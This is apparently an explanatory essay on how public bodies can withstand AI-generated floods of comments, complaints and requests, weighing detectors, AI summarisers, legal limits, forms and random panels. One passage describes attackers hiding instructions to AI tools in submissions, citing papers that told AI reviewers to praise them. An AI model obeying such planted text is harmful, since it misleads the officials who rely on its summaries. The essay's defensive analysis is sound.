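The 90% filter removes almost four fifths of the work, but the board still has more than it can read. Two in five of the remaining items are false, and the attacker can double the number of false ones for another £240. A 99% filter would solve the board's problem for now, but it would deny 15 people a hearing. It would do so in quiet months too, unless the board switched it off.

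The board could easily overlook the genuine submissions that the filter rejects. The 90% filter rejects 1,815 items, and fewer than 1% of those are genuine. If members reread 100 rejected items at random, they would have a more than 40% chance of finding no mistakes. They would learn more by running submissions they know are genuine through the filter and counting how many it rejects.

Those 15 people may also be mostly non-native English writers. Naito cites a test in which widely used AI detectors labelled more than half the essays by non-native English writers as machine-written, while simple prompting helped machine text escape detection. If 30 of the board's 300 genuine senders were non-native writers and the filter rejected half of them, they would account for all 15 mistakes. Newer detectors do better, at least on the American court complaints that Shah and Levy examined. But an honest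 person may well use AI to write a submission, so even a perfect detector would be the wrong filter for most public bodies.

### Software that reads and summarises

A body can keep every submission and use software for the first reading. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built a tool called PlanAI to summarise responses to consultations on local plans. In its first trial, the tool cut analysis time from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five other planning authorities then tried it and saved around 90% of the time, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from MHCLG, the British ministry for housing and local government.

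A 90% saving would make it much harder to overwhelm staff with a flood of comments, but the figure covers only one step. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the tool until the results were usable. Staff in Greenwich found that the tool had matched some comments to the wrong policies, and some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. The ministry, which funded the pilot, did not publish a comparison of how many important points the tool and human readers each missed.

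Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of having AI summarise their response. About 5% did so in its latest consultation, and staff analysed those responses by hand. An attacker could exploit this by opting out on every false response. Attackers can also hide instructions to the AI in their submissions. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to praise them. A summarising tool has to summarise any instructions in a submission rather than follow them.

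In the United States, the legal doubts are about what counts as an agency considering a comment. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines a housing department that uses AI to draft a rule, analyse the comments and write the replies, with one official checking each draft. The department might answer more people in more detail than before, although nobody had read even the best comments in full. Officials could also tell the software to rebut every criticism. An employee given the same order might develop doubts while writing, which is part of the reason for making people answer objections.

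Aida concedes that agencies may ignore comments even when people read them. She would let agencies experiment with AI if they disclosed it and kept people closely involved, beyond checking the result at the end. Older law gives some support to both sides. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that whoever makes a decision must consider the evidence, but that competent subordinates may sift and analyse it first. It is unsettled whether software can take the subordinates' place. An agency would be safer if it used AI to find and group arguments, and had a named official read the strongest version of each before answering it.

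### What a body may lawfully refuse

European data protection law lets a national authority charge a fee or refuse to act when someone's requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Austria's authority used this power against a man who had sent it 77 similar complaints in about 20 months. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-416/23 that the number of complaints was not enough to make them excessive, and that the authority also had to show abusive intent. If it showed this, it could choose either to charge a fee or to refuse to act, but it had to give reasons and keep its response proportionate.

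The ruling protects someone whose rights many companies have violated. But it is a poor defence against a flood of complaints, because officials can seldom tell a sender's intent from the messages alone, and gathering proof of it takes up more of their time. A campaign that spread its complaints across a thousand people would be even harder to refuse. On the shortage of staff, the court said that governments must give these authorities the resources they need.

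British freedom-of-information law depends less on motive. Public bodies assess what a request asks for, and the law does not forbid using AI to write it. A body may refuse a request if finding the material would take more than 24 hours for central government or 18 hours for most other bodies. It may add together the time needed for similar requests that arrive within 60 working days from people who appear to be working together. This would help an office that received 50 versions of one request from an obvious campaign, but a language model could make the requests look unrelated. The limit also excludes the time staff spend deciding what to withhold. A separate rule lets bodies refuse vexatious requests, but this again requires them to examine each requester's conduct.

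A pending American bill, H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would require agencies to verify as far as possible that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label comments from mass campaigns. The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026, and LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) lists no later step. The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1. FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) records that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 and reached the Senate's calendar that December. That version lapsed when that Congress ended.

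H.R. 9643 would do little to reduce how much agencies have to read, because it states that it does not affect how they consider mass comments. The original text would have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment with the number of copies, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) dropped this. A check for a human sender might stop a simple script, but not someone who pastes in a chatbot's text, which is how most of the surges since 2022 arose. The bill defines mass comments as identical or "substantively identical", so a campaign that used AI to write a different argument in each letter would probably fall outside this definition.

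### Changing what people send

A structured form can reduce reviewers' work before a submission reaches them. California's small claims courts, where plaintiffs fill in a standard form, escaped the surge in filings. Short boxes also limit how long an attacker can make each submission. But a form shuts out people whose problem does not fit the boxes, so a body that uses one needs another way to accept their submissions.

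British planning officials have tried asking chatbots for shorter text. *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, from the Planning Advisory Service for English councils, tells chatbots to recommend 800 to 1,000 words for a comment on a planning application, use only verifiable sources, and not encourage automated mass submissions. The guidelines burden nobody and may help honest residents if AI companies follow them, but an attacker can tell his chatbot to ignore them.

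Small changes can also remove a reason to cheat. Until September 2026, the form on Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented, and added any number up to 999,999 to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site then removed the question, which did not stop anyone from commenting but did not save any reading time either. Marcum and Haddad put the true number of comments on the federal grants rule at more than 164,000, a third of the figure the press had reported but about three times the number visitors could read in July.

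Some claims can be checked by machine. In South Korea, where AI-written court filings had become a problem, the authorities introduced a service that verifies whether a cited case number is genuine. An open-source project could require anyone who reports a flaw to attach a test that makes the program fail, and run the test automatically before a maintainer looks at the report. These checks work well even against good AI, because a better model still cannot make an invented case genuine. But they cannot settle questions of judgement, such as whether a new road would ruin a village, and a report that passes still takes up a maintainer's time.

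When many people make the same point, a body can answer them all with a single reply. In 2026 a Sydney go-kart track at risk of losing its lease asked its supporters to write to the council. With help from AI, they sent 3,682 submissions. The previous record was 800. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that the operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged only about 94 words, and reading them all at an ordinary pace would take about 23 hours, so most of the 45 days would have to be spent logging and answering them. Almost all the submissions supported the same side, so one published reply could have covered most of them.

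mySociety applies the same principle to information requests. Its website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes requests and their answers, so the next person with the same question may not need to ask. This works much less well for disputes in which one side wins at the other's expense, because each side still has a reason to send more.

RadicalxChange suggests using software to find positions supported by people who usually disagree, so that ten thousand copies of one opinion would count as one view. This works well against a crude campaign, but it rewards an attacker who can invent many different people with different opinions who happen to agree on his point. Language models are good at inventing such people. RadicalxChange relies on checking where submissions come from to catch this, so the system would still need identity checks.

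A body can also choose among submissions at random. The British Academy does this for grant applications that score above a cutoff, so it doesn't have to rank them more finely. Random choice treats honest applicants equally, but a convincing decoy would be as likely to be chosen as an honest application.

Panels drawn by lot give stronger protection, because nobody can gain a seat by sending more submissions. From late 2016, 99 randomly selected members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on the country's abortion law, hearing and questioning experts before they voted. The public sent about 13,000 submissions, but an attacker who used excellent AI to send many more could not have gained an extra vote or any more influence over the membership than anyone else. Such a panel takes months and a large staff, and most of the public can take part only by writing in. It suits a few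 difficult questions a year, but would be impractical for a planning office with 300 applications a month.

### If closing the door is what the attacker wanted

An attacker who wants the public shut out succeeds if the body adopts the harsher of these defences. RadicalxChange objects that fees, caps and narrower channels treat a citizen who has finally found the right words the same way as a bot campaign. Of the two, the citizen is more likely to give up. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction falls hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with computers, and an organised attacker is usually neither.

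Naito replies that an overloaded body is already rationing access, only less openly. It makes people wait, skims what they send, or relies on signals such as the name of the sender's institution, which hurts anyone not from a well-known one. People at least know about an explicit limit and can challenge it. This argument is convincing for a body that has been overloaded for years, but weaker for one facing a flood that may stop next month, because a short delay may do less harm than turning people away.

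The right response also depends on what the attacker wants. A cap that lets the body decide on time defeats an attacker who wants delay, though it inconveniences others. But closing the public's channel gives a company whose lobbyists already meet officials what it wants. Against such a company, the body would do better to keep the channel open and read a random sample of submissions, or to limit the company's private access as well.

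RadicalxChange would prefer that governments build the capacity to listen before a flood arrives. That is the better course where there is time, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that new systems often need legislation and can take years, while an office under pressure can impose a fee or close an inbox within days. Bodies will therefore sometimes have to restrict access. How long a restriction lasts matters because an attacker must keep up the flood to maintain a cap that lapses when the backlog clears, but needs only one flood to cause a permanent closure.
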